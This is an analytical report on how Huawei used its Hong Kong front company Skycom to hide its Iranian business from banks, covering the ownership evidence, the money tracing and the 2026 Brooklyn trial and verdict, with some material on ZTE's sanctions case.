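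The change of leadership was less complete than it appears from the settlement. The judge wrote that the outgoing executives chose their own successors, and the monitor reported that many of those dismissed were still involved in subsidiaries and affiliates. The judge summed up ZTE's record of compliance as "sometimes".

Supervision of ZTE clearly became stricter. The effect on other exporters is much harder to judge, because nobody can count the schemes they considered and gave up. The reprieve probably weakened the threat for companies as large as ZTE, but less so for smaller firms, because two presidents were unlikely to discuss their survival.

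### Supervision and investigations since 2022

ZTE's probation with BIS is due to last until June 2028. Until then the $400 million stays in escrow, the ten-year ban remains suspended, and the settlement requires ZTE to keep a coordinator.

The Justice Department has also investigated ZTE for suspected bribery of foreign officials. *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* (Freifeld and Lynch, 2025) cited two unnamed people who said ZTE might pay more than $1 billion to settle the matter. The investigation covered South America and other regions, according to The Standard's *China's ZTE may pay more than US$1 billion to the US*. ZTE confirmed the next day that it was in "ongoing communications" with the department and promised to defend its interests (Rubenfeld, 2025, *ZTE in 'ongoing communications' with US DOJ over foreign bribery allegations*). It did not confirm the sum, and neither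 side appears to have announced an outcome.

The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, has pursued ZTE over its business in the United States. It keeps a "Covered List" of companies whose equipment it considers a security risk, and it opened an investigation into whether some of them were evading its restrictions, according to Engadget's *The FCC is investigating whether Huawei, other Chinese companies are evading US*. *FCC Wants To Fine Covered Chinese Cos. $188K* (Dreid, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the commission proposed fining ZTE and another Chinese company, Hytera, for failing to disclose all their corporate identities.

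## Huawei's control of Skycom

ZTE used two employees' side business and, later, an outside cable maker as its front companies in Iran, while Huawei used a company it already owned. Skycom, registered in Hong Kong, contracted with Iranian phone operators and collected their payments, while Huawei described it to reporters and banks as a local partner. Much of the Brooklyn case depended on whether that description was true, because Huawei could claim to know nothing about sanctions broken by an independent company but was responsible for Skycom's dollar payments if Skycom was its own business.

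### Owners and directors

The fullest account of Skycom's ownership is in the statement of facts attached to the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer. Meng signed the agreement in 2021 and accepted the statement as true. Under such an agreement, prosecutors drop the charges after a set time if the accused keeps its terms.

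According to that statement, a Huawei subsidiary called Hua Ying Management owned all of Skycom in February 2007. That November, Hua Ying transferred its shares to Canicula Holdings, which Huawei also controlled. On paper, Huawei no longer had a stake in Skycom. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020) describes Canicula, without naming it, as "purportedly a third party". Security Boulevard's *Huawei CFO, US DoJ Reach Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) reports that Reuters had published its own research in January 2019 that put both Skycom and Canicula under Huawei's control.

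Neither Meng's statement nor the indictments give a price or a source of funds for the transfer of Skycom's shares to Canicula. If Canicula had paid a fair price with its own money, Huawei could at least argue that the sale was real, but a loan from Huawei or no payment at all would make it look like a change of name. The price is less important because prosecutors relied on Huawei's control of Canicula, and if Huawei controlled the buyer, it would have kept both Skycom and the money whatever the price.

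Huawei's reason for the transfer is also uncertain, but it may have wanted its records to fit better with what its founder had told the FBI. On 11 July 2007, he told agents in New York that Huawei had not dealt directly with any Iranian company, and that he believed it had sold equipment to a third party, possibly in Egypt, which resold it to Iran. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2019) treats these statements as false. Hua Ying still owned Skycom at the time of the interview and transferred it four months later, though prosecutors did not connect the two events.

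Meng was the secretary of Hua Ying when it transferred the shares. She sat on Skycom's board from February 2008 to April 2009. The other directors were also Huawei employees, as were those who served after she left. Huawei later said she had joined to help it understand Skycom's finances and to monitor Skycom's compliance with the law.

Meng joined Skycom's board three months after Huawei had supposedly sold its last shares in the company, and Huawei supplied all of the directors. A manufacturer might reasonably want a seat on the board of an important distributor, but a seller does not normally fill the whole board of a company it has just sold.

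Huawei's paperwork was also inconsistent with the sale. In August 2012, the company listed Skycom among "other Huawei subsidiaries" in English-language corporate documents. Four months later, it told Reuters that Skycom was one of its "major local partners".

### Staff and management

Meng's statement also describes how Huawei ran Skycom between 2010 and 2014. Ownership records alone would not prove this control, since a holding company can leave a business to its managers. According to the statement, Huawei made all of Skycom's significant business decisions. Skycom's country manager, who headed the business, was a Huawei employee. Its staff used huawei.com email addresses and believed they worked for Huawei.

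The email addresses alone are weak evidence, because companies often give them to contractors. The country manager's position is stronger evidence, because an independent distributor would be unlikely to let its main supplier's employee run the company.

Bank signing rights also help show who controlled Skycom, because signatories can move the money in an account. A 2019 Reuters investigation found documents showing that at least three people had signing rights over both Huawei's and Skycom's accounts in Iran.

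A British staffing company supplied the engineers Skycom needed in Iran to support its work for phone operators there. Huawei employees negotiated with the staffing company and made the contracts on Skycom's behalf. Huawei then paid the staffing company at least $7.5 million from Skycom's bank accounts in Asia, in about 80 dollar payments that cleared through the United States.

Each of these payments would have looked to a bank like a small Hong Kong company paying a British recruiter. The payment instruction did not have to mention Huawei or Iran, although Huawei had arranged the contract and the engineers were working in Iran.

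On 17 September 2026, an engineer born in Tehran testified at the trial that he had worked for Huawei on projects for the Iranian government, although Skycom was technically his employer, as Bishop (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. He could say who gave him his work, although he could not have known who owned Skycom. His evidence supports Meng's admission that Skycom's employees thought they worked for Huawei.

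Three Iranian witnesses also testified about Huawei's and Skycom's business in Iran. Judge Donnelly closed the courtroom for their testimony because she thought the Iranian government could identify them from the details, even if they used false names, and might retaliate. The court planned to release redacted transcripts afterwards.

Skycom seems to have served customers that Huawei particularly did not want to be publicly linked to. In 2012 Huawei gave the House Intelligence Committee a chart that listed several of its Iranian clients. Prosecutors alleged that the chart left out other large clients that Skycom was serving and that had links to the Iranian government. They also alleged that Huawei used the code "A2" for Iran in internal documents, much as ZTE had used "YL", but had no such codes for countries that were not under sanctions.

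### How much weight Meng's statement can bear

Much of the public evidence on ownership and management comes from Meng. She had a strong reason to sign the agreement, because it ended her extradition case in Canada after almost three years and let her go home. She did not plead guilty, and she accepted the facts only "to the best of her information and belief".

Her statement is still good evidence. She had been Hua Ying's secretary and a Skycom director, so she knew the ownership arrangements firsthand, and the admissions damaged her and her father's company. Prosecutors could also have revived the charges if she had contradicted the statement while the agreement was in force.

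Huawei tried to keep the statement out of its trial. In June 2026 Judge Donnelly ruled that prosecutors could use it because Meng was still Huawei's chief financial officer and had described her own conduct in that job. The judge also found that Huawei had "adopted" the statement, according to The Standard's *Huawei CFOs admissions can be used against company at criminal trial*. IBTimes UK's *Huawei Supplied Cameras That Helped Iran Monitor Protests* (2026) reported that prosecutors then showed the statement to the jurors. Meng did not testify, so nobody could question her about it before the jury.

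### The money trail

On 21 October 2026, prosecutors used bank records to show what Skycom did with the money it received from Iran. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal described the evidence in some detail. Prosecutors followed one payment from 2014 through three transfers:

1. The Mobile Communications Company of Iran (MCCI), a large mobile operator, paid Skycom about $11.77 million.
2. A few days later, Skycom sent almost the same amount to Huawei.
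3. Huawei sent $5 million of it to Futurewei, its research subsidiary in the United States.

JPMorgan Chase or Citibank in New York handled each transfer. The first transfer is probably the most important for the sanctions charges, because a New York bank was handling an Iranian company's payment. The second connects the payment to Huawei, and the third connects it to Huawei's business in the United States.

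Skycom's invoices and contracts gave prices in dollars but required its Iranian customers to pay in rials, Iran's currency. If MCCI followed those terms for the first transfer, somebody had to change the rials into dollars before a New York bank could handle the payment. World Journal did not report how the conversion worked, but the most likely explanation is that MCCI paid an exchange house or trading company, which then sent dollars to Skycom in its own name.

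Prosecutors also presented a chart of all payments between Skycom and Huawei companies that passed through US banks from 2012 to 2014. Skycom sent Huawei companies about $95.9 million, and Huawei sent Skycom $5 million, separate from the $5 million that went to Futurewei.

This imbalance is weaker evidence of control than it looks. A genuine distributor also pays the manufacturer much more than it receives, because it buys the manufacturer's equipment. Skycom might well have paid Huawei $95.9 million and received very little even if it had been the independent agent that Huawei described.

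The speed and size of the 2014 transfer are more informative. An independent company usually keeps a margin and pays its suppliers when their invoices fall due. Skycom passed on nearly the whole payment within days, and prosecutors said it often moved its customers' money to Huawei quickly. But a distributor that had promised to pay its supplier as soon as its own customer paid would have done much the same. The payments are convincing mainly when combined with the evidence that Huawei employees were running Skycom.

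The $95.9 million also overlaps with the roughly $100 million in Meng's statement, so adding them would double-count some payments. Meng's figure covers all of Skycom's dollar transactions through one bank between 2010 and 2014, whoever received the money, including the $7.5 million for the British staffing company. The $95.9 million from the trial covers a shorter period and only payments to Huawei companies.

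Most of Skycom's individual payments were probably far smaller than the one from MCCI. In 2019, the US Department of Justice listed five transactions in dollars that Skycom had caused US banks to process in 2013 and 2014. They ranged from $14,835.22 to $118,842.45 and totaled about $314,000. They were roughly the size of the payments to the staffing company, though prosecutors did not say what the five transactions were for. A clearing bank would have had little reason to stop such small payments unless it already suspected Skycom.

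### How far the tracing depends on an assumption

Once money is in a bank account, nobody can tell one dollar from another. If Skycom already had money in its account when MCCI's payment arrived, the dollars it sent to Huawei could have come from the earlier balance, MCCI's payment or both. An investigator tracing MCCI's money has to adopt a rule for deciding which dollars count as MCCI's.

The prosecution's witness used the "last in, first out" method, which treats the money paid into an account most recently as the first to leave it. Alternatives include "first in, first out", which treats the oldest money as the first to leave, and a proportional rule, which treats each transfer as a mixture of everything in the account.

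An example with invented balances shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose Skycom had $3 million in its account before MCCI's $11.77 million arrived, and then sent Huawei $11.7 million. Suppose also that Huawei's account already held $100 million and received only Skycom's payment before Huawei paid Futurewei.

| Rule | MCCI money in Skycom's $11.7m transfer to Huawei | MCCI money in Huawei's $5m transfer to Futurewei |
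|---|---|---|
| Last in, first out | $11.7m | $5m |
| Proportional | $9.3m | $0.4m |
| First in, first out | $8.7m | None |

The choice among the three rules makes only a moderate difference to the transfer from Skycom to Huawei. Under all three, most of the money came from MCCI, because MCCI's payment was large compared with Skycom's existing balance. A much larger opening balance would weaken this result, but Skycom did most of its business in Iran, so the older money had probably come from Iranian customers too.

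The result for the transfer to Futurewei depends almost entirely on the tracing rule. Huawei's revenue in 2014 was about $46 billion, or more than $120 million a day, so it could easily have paid Futurewei $5 million without any money from Iran. Even the "last in, first out" result depends on the order of the deposits. If a German customer's payment of $5 million or more had reached Huawei's account just after Skycom's transfer, the same method would have traced Futurewei's money to Germany.

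Bank records show directly that Skycom sent Huawei companies $95.9 million through US banks. An investigator needs a tracing rule only to connect particular dollars with a particular Iranian customer, or to follow them after they reached Huawei.

Huawei's lawyers focused on the weakest part of the money trail. One of the company's defences began to emerge as jurors heard testimony about what Bishop (2026), reporting that night, called "the money trail, or lack thereof" between Skycom and Huawei's American payroll. The objection is fair. Prosecutors could show that Huawei received money from Iran and that it paid for its American business, but both are routine for a large company and don't by themselves show that the Iranian money funded the American business.

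Prosecutors may have wanted the American link for the racketeering charge. In the 2020 indictment, they accused Huawei of using income from stolen technology to build its business, including in the United States. The Iranian money could have supported a similar argument. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, but it gave no reasons and the charge had other elements, so the acquittal does not show that the jurors rejected the tracing.

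The question could return at sentencing. In 2019 prosecutors gave notice that they would seek any property involved in money laundering or "traceable to such property". They also reserved the right to take other assets if Huawei had mixed the money with its own and nobody could easily separate it. A dispute over tracing might therefore affect which assets Huawei has to give up more than how much it has to pay.

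### Huawei's account of a business partner

Huawei told Reuters in December 2012 that Skycom was a major local partner, and in January 2013 it described the relationship to Reuters as "a normal business partnership". It said that it followed the law and required partners such as Skycom to do the same.

When Meng entered the United States in early 2014, she was carrying an electronic device that contained a longer version, in a file headed "Suggested Talking Points". The file's location in the device's memory suggested that somebody had deleted it. According to the file, Skycom dated from 1998 and was "one of the agents for Huawei products and services", Huawei had once held shares in Skycom but no longer did, and Skycom had promised to obey export controls.

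Parts of this account were true. Skycom did supply Huawei's products and services in Iran, and Hua Ying had transferred its shares in Skycom. Equipment makers commonly sell through local agents and sometimes own part of an agent for a while. A reader who knew only these facts would have had no reason to doubt the rest.

The account was misleading mainly because it left out Canicula. Huawei could truthfully say that Hua Ying had given up its shares, but the new owner, Canicula, was also under Huawei's control. Meng admitted in 2021 that she had told a bank Skycom was a partner, knowing that it was not. Huawei pleaded not guilty, but after that admission its lawyers could hardly tell a jury that Skycom had been independent. According to Hürriyet Daily News, they argued that the banks had known about Huawei's operations in Iran.

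### What the jury decided about Skycom

The jurors gave only a general verdict on each count and did not decide separately who owned Skycom. But to find Huawei guilty of the sanctions offences, they had to hold it responsible for services that US banks performed for Iran. Those services were mostly Skycom's dollar payments, and it is hard to see how Huawei could be guilty of causing them unless it directed Skycom's business. The bank fraud conviction reveals less about Skycom, because prosecutors had accused Huawei of several false statements to its banks and the jurors need not have relied on the one about Skycom being a partner.

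The Justice Department went further when it announced the verdict, calling Skycom a wholly owned subsidiary, according to Business Standard's *Huawei convicted in US of aiding Iran, bank fraud and stealing*. This was true in February 2007, when Hua Ying held all the shares. Whether it was still true after November depends on who owned Canicula. Meng's statement and the indictments establish only that Huawei controlled Canicula, which it could have done without owning it, for instance by having somebody else hold the shares.

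Prosecutors had described Skycom more carefully in the indictments, as an "unofficial subsidiary" that "functioned as" Huawei's Iranian subsidiary. In July 2025 Judge Donnelly let the case go ahead because prosecutors had adequately alleged that Skycom "operated as Huawei's Iranian subsidiary", as MyJoyOnline reported. The banks were worried about whose Iranian business they were handling, so who controlled Skycom mattered more than who its registered shareholders were.

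The jury probably did not consider the allegation that a US citizen had provided telecommunications services in Iran as a Skycom employee, which was the basis for two counts in the 2019 indictment. By April 2026 the indictment had 14 counts, and shortly before the trial prosecutors dropped two sanctions charges, counts 11 and 12, according to Fierce Network (2026). If the new indictment followed the order of the 2019 one, with money laundering and obstruction last, these were the two counts about the employee. It is unclear whether he was the engineer who testified in September. The engineer is a US citizen now, but the charges required the employee to have been a US citizen while he worked in Iran.

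### Why Skycom was not convicted

Skycom was a defendant in the 2019 indictment, which named it in 10 of the 13 counts, and was a defendant again in 2020. The jury convicted Huawei, Huawei Device (a Chinese phone company) and two American subsidiaries, Futurewei and Huawei Device USA. Skycom was not on trial, so the jury neither convicted nor acquitted it. *Ex-HSBC Exec Tells Jury Huawei CFO Vouched For Iran Biz* (Bishop, 2026), a report on the former executive's testimony, described the case as the trial of Huawei and three subsidiaries.

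The probable reason is that Skycom "ceased to exist no later than 2017", according to a footnote to Meng's statement. Prosecutors brought their first charges in 2018. A company that no longer exists has nobody to enter a plea or instruct lawyers, and no assets to pay a fine with. Prosecutors do not seem to have explained publicly what became of the charges against Skycom.

Prosecutors may not have lost much by leaving Skycom out. They could use its bank records, its former staff and Meng's admissions to prove what it had done, and hold Huawei responsible. If the MCCI payment was typical, Skycom had also passed nearly all its money on to Huawei, so the government could have collected little from it even after a conviction.

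## What Huawei told its banks, and the 2026 verdict

Huawei had disguised its control of Skycom since 2007, but its banks had little reason to ask about Skycom until Reuters wrote about it at the end of 2012. Huawei's answers to the banks' questions became the basis of the bank fraud charges.

### Two Reuters articles

Steve Stecklow, who had exposed ZTE's Iranian contracts that spring, published the first article on 30 December 2012, according to Asia Society's *Asia Briefing*. The article, which ITWeb carried in full, described an October 2010 offer to MCCI, the Iranian mobile operator whose 2014 payment prosecutors later traced through New York. Skycom would double the capacity of MCCI's billing system to 40 million prepaid customers for €19.9 million. The offer included at least €1.3 million of new Hewlett-Packard equipment under US embargo: a server, 20 disk arrays, 22 switches and software.

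At least 13 pages of the offer carried Huawei's logo and the words "Huawei confidential". Huawei replied that its partner Skycom had submitted the document as a bid, and that neither company had supplied the American equipment. MCCI already had 22 Hewlett-Packard servers, which Huawei said it hadn't supplied either.

Reuters therefore had proof of an offer but not of a sale. It had better evidence that Huawei and Skycom were close. An Iranian recruitment website described Skycom the way Huawei described itself, as an employee-owned company serving a third of the world's population. Some telecoms workers listed "Huawei-skycom" as their employer on LinkedIn, and an Iranian manager who had visited Skycom's Tehran office said everybody there carried Huawei badges.

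The second article, *Huawei CFO linked to firm that offered HP kit to Iran* (Stecklow, 2013), appeared on 31 January 2013. It used Hong Kong company records to show that Meng Wanzhou had sat on Skycom's board in 2008 and 2009. This was awkward for Huawei because Meng, as chief financial officer, was responsible for its relations with banks, and any banker could look up the same records.

Reuters later obtained internal Huawei papers that cast doubt on the company's denials. According to Radio Farda, they included two packing lists from 2010 that showed Huawei was directly involved in sending prohibited American computer equipment to Iran. Other papers placed the start of Huawei's efforts to obscure its ties to Skycom after the December 2012 article. That account must be incomplete, because Huawei had transferred Skycom's shares to Canicula five years earlier. More likely, Huawei was already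 hiding its ties to Skycom and had to defend the arrangement for the first time after the article appeared.

In the 2020 indictment, the US Department of Justice alleged that Huawei's banks relied on its published denials to Reuters when deciding whether to keep it as a customer. Huawei employees then repeated the denials directly to the banks. HSBC and Standard Chartered, two British banks with large Asian businesses, both kept Huawei as a customer, according to senior bankers' testimony reported in MLex's *HSBC, StanChart kept Huawei as client after it denied Iran reports*.

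### Meng's slides

Meng asked for a meeting with an HSBC executive in about June 2013, and they met on 22 August. She gave Huawei's explanation in Chinese, through an interpreter, using a 17-slide presentation. HSBC asked for an English version, and Meng had one delivered by hand on 3 September, according to NZ Herald's *Huawei PowerPoint presentation at centre of US case in China stoush*. Prosecutors eventually obtained the written explanation too.

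In the 2020 indictment, prosecutors called five statements in the presentation false. Most of them contained something true.

| Statement on the slides | What was true | What was false or in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei obeyed UN, US and EU sanctions in Iran | Selling its own equipment there did not necessarily break US law | Skycom's dollar payments went through US banks |
| Huawei had never supplied technology for monitoring, tracking or filtering in Iran | Huawei had publicly denied doing so since 2011 | Prosecutors alleged that Iran used its equipment against protesters in 2009 |
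| Huawei's dealings with Skycom were "normal business cooperation" | Skycom did sell and service Huawei products | Huawei controlled Skycom |
| Meng had joined Skycom's board to follow its finances and monitor its compliance | She had been a director | Huawei already ran the company, and its employees filled the board |
| Huawei's subsidiaries in sensitive countries would have no accounts or transactions with HSBC | This could be true only if Skycom was not one of them | HSBC and its US subsidiary cleared over $100 million of Skycom-related transactions |

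Apart from the denial about surveillance, the statements depended largely on Skycom being independent. If it had been, Huawei could have truthfully called the relationship normal, and Skycom's payments would not have broken the promise about Huawei's subsidiaries. HSBC therefore needed to find out who controlled Skycom, rather than uncover five separate lies.

The true details made that harder, because a banker could confirm them in the Hong Kong registry. The registry would have listed Canicula as the new owner but not shown that Huawei controlled it.

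When Meng first appeared in court in Canada, her lawyer called it "preposterous" to suggest that the slides had persuaded HSBC to keep serving Huawei. He also questioned whether she had intended to deceive anyone, since a large company department had produced the slides. The second argument became much weaker in 2021, when she admitted knowing that Skycom was not the independent partner she had described.

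### Why HSBC accepted the explanation

HSBC had a strong reason to take the Reuters articles seriously. In December 2012, the month the first one appeared, the bank agreed to pay $1.9 billion to avoid an American indictment over money laundering and sanctions failures. Prosecutors could revive the charges if the bank committed new crimes.

According to Bishop, a former HSBC executive testified on 30 September 2026 that, after Meng's assurances at the 2013 meeting, he had thought Huawei's Iranian business was legitimate. His reaction was understandable, because Meng was the chief financial officer of one of the world's largest equipment makers and had answered the bank's concerns in person and then in writing. A banker might also have believed her because a false answer carried serious risks for Huawei.

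But the executive was unlikely to testify that he had always known Skycom belonged to Huawei, because that would have implicated both him and the bank. HSBC also risked losing a large customer if it disbelieved Meng. It could have searched its own records for Skycom's payments or asked who owned Canicula. It is unclear how thoroughly the bank looked, but it kept Huawei as a customer for another four years.

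Huawei also misled banks about North Korea, according to the indictment. In March 2013, its employees told one bank that the company had no business there, although it had worked on projects in the country since at least 2008. Shipping instructions to a supplier that year specified that goods bound for North Korea should not carry Huawei's logo.

### HSBC finds the payments and leaves

Ralph Nash, who worked at HSBC from 2014 to 2025, told the jury on 7 October 2026 how the bank's relationship with Huawei ended. HSBC's policy was to refuse payments involving Iran, North Korea or Syria in any currency. In 2016, the bank noticed that Huawei had used agencies to pay dollars to employees and contractors in Iran and other sanctioned countries, according to World Journal.

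These payments resemble the ones to the British staffing company that supplied Skycom's engineers. It is unclear from Nash's account, as the newspaper reported it, whether they were the same payments, which ended in 2014, or later ones. Either way, HSBC found them through its own checks, about three years after Meng told the bank that Huawei's business in Iran complied with sanctions.

HSBC first asked Huawei to sign a promise not to use the bank for such payments again. The two sides argued over the wording for weeks or months, and Huawei did not sign until mid-2017. At about the same time, senior HSBC managers decided to end the relationship. Nash and other officials told Huawei at its London office on 11 August. Huawei's representatives did not challenge the decision and asked few questions, mainly about timing. Nash thought this was a flat reaction to losing one of the company's main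 banks.

Huawei paid more attention to how HSBC would describe the decision. It asked to see a draft of the bank's letter and returned it more than two months later, with changes that presented the withdrawal as a mutual decision. HSBC rejected the changes and stated in its final letter, dated 4 December, that the decision was its own.

HSBC expected the withdrawal, which it called "Project Land", to take about two years because it could not simply cancel loans and guarantees. Its outstanding guarantees for Huawei fell from $390 million in November 2017 to $270 million in January 2018, and some ran until 2039. Nash said that closing accounts suddenly could have disrupted Huawei's telecoms business.

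### What BNP Paribas heard

Huawei now needed another bank. Christopher Kramme, then a senior manager at the French bank BNP Paribas, testified on the same day as Nash. Internal emails showed that Meng had shortlisted BNP Paribas and the Dutch bank ING as backups for managing Huawei's cash, aiming to replace HSBC, Citibank or Standard Chartered. Meng sent someone to Paris to assess BNP Paribas.

After meeting Huawei's staff in November 2017, Kramme told his superiors that the company was planning to move business away from HSBC. They had described HSBC as an existing bank but had not mentioned that HSBC had ended the relationship. Kramme testified that banks very rarely drop a customer, and that he would have seen it as a serious warning if he had learned that Huawei was deliberately hiding HSBC's decision.

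Huawei's description of HSBC was literally true, since HSBC was still providing guarantees and had not yet sent its final letter. Huawei was also truthful in saying that it was moving its business, but a banker who heard only that would naturally assume that Huawei had chosen to leave. On Kramme's account, Huawei misled BNP Paribas mainly by omission.

In the 2020 indictment, prosecutors alleged a more direct lie. They accused Huawei employees of telling the American subsidiary of another bank that Huawei was thinking of leaving HSBC because of poor service. The indictment does not name this bank, which may or may not have been BNP Paribas. One email shown to the jury mentioned Huawei's complaint that a global bank had delayed a project by failing to supply up-to-date payment software. Huawei may have been unhappy with the service, but that was not why HSBC was ending the relationship.

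HSBC was not very open about the withdrawal either. It told Huawei that the two companies' nearly 400,000 employees might speculate about the split, and encouraged Huawei to prepare an explanation. In January 2018, HSBC told the heads of its subsidiaries that Huawei was telling Huawei staff it wanted to spread its business among more banks, and asked them to respect that decision. Nash admitted that this was not the full story, and that HSBC would have answered "no comment" if another bank had asked. He denied that HSBC had ever suggested lying to other banks.

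### How the records reached prosecutors

US prosecutors could subpoena records from the New York banks that had cleared Skycom's dollar payments. To prove fraud, they also needed to know what Huawei had told its bankers in Asia, and HSBC was in the best position to tell them.

HSBC's 2012 agreement required it to cooperate with the Justice Department and accept an independent monitor for five years. Reuters reported in 2019 that HSBC had investigated Huawei's links to Skycom in late 2016 and 2017 and given its findings to the department. Chinese state media accused the bank of setting a trap for Huawei. HSBC denied this, saying it had only answered the department's requests and that the American investigation had begun before the bank became involved in late 2016.

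The accusation of a trap fits poorly with the order of events, because Meng herself asked for the 2013 meeting and HSBC kept serving Huawei for years afterwards. But the bank had its own reason to help prosecutors. Its agreement was due to expire in December 2017, and it hoped the department would then drop the charges against it. A bank in that position would want to show that Huawei had deceived it and that it had not taken part willingly.

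### Meng's arrest and the Canadian case

Canadian police arrested Meng on 1 December 2018 as she changed planes in Vancouver. The American warrant was based on a sealed indictment that accused her and Huawei of bank fraud. A judge released her on bail of C$10 million, and she spent almost three years under house arrest while she fought extradition.

Canada extradites people only for conduct that would also be a crime there. Meng's lawyers argued that her conduct would not have been a crime in Canada. They said Canada no longer had comparable sanctions on Iran, so a Canadian bank would have risked nothing by handling the payments. In May 2020, Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes of the British Columbia Supreme Court rejected the argument. She held that the essence of the case was fraud, which is a crime in Canada, and that a court could consider American sanctions to understand how the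 lie had put HSBC at risk.

The ruling treated lying to a bank as separate from trading with Iran, much as American prosecutors had done by charging bank fraud as well as sanctions violations. It did not endorse American jurisdiction over the trade itself. If a company deceives a bank to get around an embargo, its executives may therefore face extradition requests even in countries that do not share the embargo.

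Holmes never decided whether to send Meng to the United States. In September 2021, Meng appeared by video before the Brooklyn court and signed the agreement that let her fly home. China released two Canadians soon afterwards and allowed two American siblings to leave the country, according to The Standard. The Brooklyn court dismissed the charges against Meng in 2022, but the case against Huawei continued.

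### The trial

In July 2025, Judge Donnelly let all 16 counts of the 2020 indictment stand, according to Business Standard's *US judge rules Huawei to face criminal charges over tech theft*. Prosecutors later cut the case to 14 counts, and then to 12 by the time the jury began deliberating. Jury selection started on 8 September 2026. Prosecutors called more than 60 witnesses and the defence called about 15.

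On 7 October a former FBI agent, Leigh Ann Sweeney, read Meng's statement of facts to the jury, according to MLex's *US jury hears Huawei finance chief's bank fraud admission at company's trial*. The statement was important evidence because the case otherwise relied heavily on bankers' memories of conversations from up to 13 years earlier.

The judge allowed the three Iranian witnesses and another prosecution witness to testify in closed court, World Journal reported. The jurors heard all four, but outsiders cannot fully weigh the evidence on Iran because part of it remained hidden from the public.

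The prosecution's closing argument on 16 November took about six hours, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors conclude closing arguments in Huawei case*. Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, replied the next day that the government "began with guilt and worked backwards", according to The Business Times' *Huawei says US put ‘sinister spin’ on business activities*. He told jurors that the banks all knew Huawei operated in Iran, accepted the risk and competed for its business.

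### Did the banks already know?

Heberlig was right that the banks knew Huawei did business in Iran. Huawei had discussed it in public, and Meng's slides described how the company operated there. On 10 November, the defence showed many documents to suggest that HSBC and Standard Chartered were well aware of this business, according to Bishop.

He also had good evidence that banks wanted Huawei's money. HSBC's staff kept selling services to Huawei until the London meeting. BNP Paribas held a "BNP Bank Day" for Huawei and internally described the company as cash-rich. Kramme agreed that his bank had been pursuing Huawei's business at the time. After HSBC withdrew, its American branch still cleared dollar payments that Huawei made through other banks, though Nash had no reason to think they involved Iran.

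But a bank can know that a customer sells phone networks in Iran without knowing that it is handling the customer's Iranian payments. A foreign bank could lawfully serve Huawei while Huawei sold Chinese equipment to Iranian operators, as long as the bank kept the Iranian money out of the American financial system. Meng had assured HSBC that it would not handle that money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Huawei employees had also told banks that the company had only limited operations in Iran.

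To rebut the charge fully, the defence needed to show that the people deciding whether to keep Huawei as a client knew who controlled Skycom. In Canada, Meng's lawyers had similarly tried to use internal HSBC emails to show that bank staff understood the relationship. Holmes refused to admit the emails in July 2021 because an extradition judge does not decide which side's evidence is right, so the defence could make the argument properly only in Brooklyn.

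Some HSBC employees may well have known or guessed that Huawei controlled Skycom. The two companies were closely associated, Skycom's dollar payments were large, and Reuters had reported that its staff carried Huawei badges. But a relationship manager has little incentive to report such a suspicion about a valuable customer to the compliance department.

Prosecutors had to prove that Huawei's false statements were capable of influencing HSBC's decision, but not that the bank had relied on them or been careful. Evidence that a few bank employees knew the truth would therefore not have been enough to acquit Huawei if their superiors still needed the company's assurance before they could keep the account.

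If the banks already knew everything, it is hard to explain why Meng prepared 17 slides describing Skycom as a partner. The defence could answer that HSBC wanted a document for its files so that it could keep a profitable customer and blame Huawei if anything went wrong. This is plausible and would embarrass HSBC, but it would also mean that Huawei knowingly supplied a false document to help the bank get past its own controls.

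The defence was even weaker against the sanctions charges, because evidence of what HSBC knew in Hong Kong would not show that the clearing banks in New York understood what they were handling. The embargo also prohibited the service to Iran whether or not a bank had agreed to take the risk.

The jury convicted Huawei of bank fraud, so it must have rejected at least part of the defence. A general verdict does not show whether the jurors thought the banks were unaware or thought that what the banks knew didn't matter.

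### The verdict and how each side read it

On 24 November 2026, the jury found Huawei guilty on 10 of the 12 counts and acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The convictions were for wire and bank fraud, conspiracy to defraud the United States, sanctions violations, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, according to Republic World's *'Violated Law': US DOJ Justifies Chinese Tech Giant Huawei's Conviction*. The trade-secret part of the case had little to do with Iran and concerned technology belonging to five companies, including Cisco and T-Mobile.

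The US attorney in Brooklyn, Joseph Nocella, described Huawei's crimes as a "decades-long pattern". Heberlig called the racketeering acquittal a "profound rejection" of the government's claim that the company was corrupt from top to bottom, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). Huawei said the acquittal confirmed that the allegations had no factual basis.

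Huawei's reading goes too far. Prosecutors had listed bank fraud, wire fraud, money laundering and trade-secret theft among the crimes in the alleged racketeering, and the jury convicted Huawei of offences of each kind. As charged in 2020, racketeering conspiracy also required an agreement to invest the proceeds of such crimes in the business. The jurors could have doubted that part and still believed that Huawei had lied to its banks. But Nocella's summary is also generous to his own side, since the jury had just acquitted Huawei of the charge that tied the separate episodes into one criminal enterprise.

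The other acquittal, on the charge of conspiring to obstruct the criminal investigation, matters more for the history of the concealment. Prosecutors alleged that when Huawei learned of the investigation in 2017, it moved witnesses who knew about its Iranian business to China and destroyed or hid evidence in the United States. The jury did not find this proved beyond reasonable doubt. The verdict still supports the claim that Huawei lied to keep its bank accounts.

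Judge Donnelly is due to sentence Huawei on 14 September 2027. It faces fines, forfeiture and possibly payments to its victims, which together could run to billions of dollars. After the verdict, Heberlig declined to estimate the amount but said the racketeering acquittal could make a significant difference, according to a Reuters report carried by Cybernews. He expects Huawei to appeal the convictions.

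## How each concealment came to light, and what it cost

ZTE pleaded guilty five years to the day after Reuters first wrote about its Iranian sales, and the Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei almost fourteen years after Reuters first wrote about Skycom. In both cases journalists exposed the trade long before officials could prove who was responsible. But the public learned of ZTE's later deceptions only after ZTE had confessed to the government.

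### Dates and delays

| | ZTE's first Iranian sales | ZTE's resumed sales | ZTE's disciplinary letters | Huawei's use of Skycom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 January 2010, first listed shipment | 31 July 2014, first consignment | 30 November 2016, first letter | November 2007, transfer of shares to Canicula |
| First public exposure | 22 March 2012, Reuters article | 7 March 2017, settlements announced | 15 April 2018, denial order | 30 December 2012, Reuters article |
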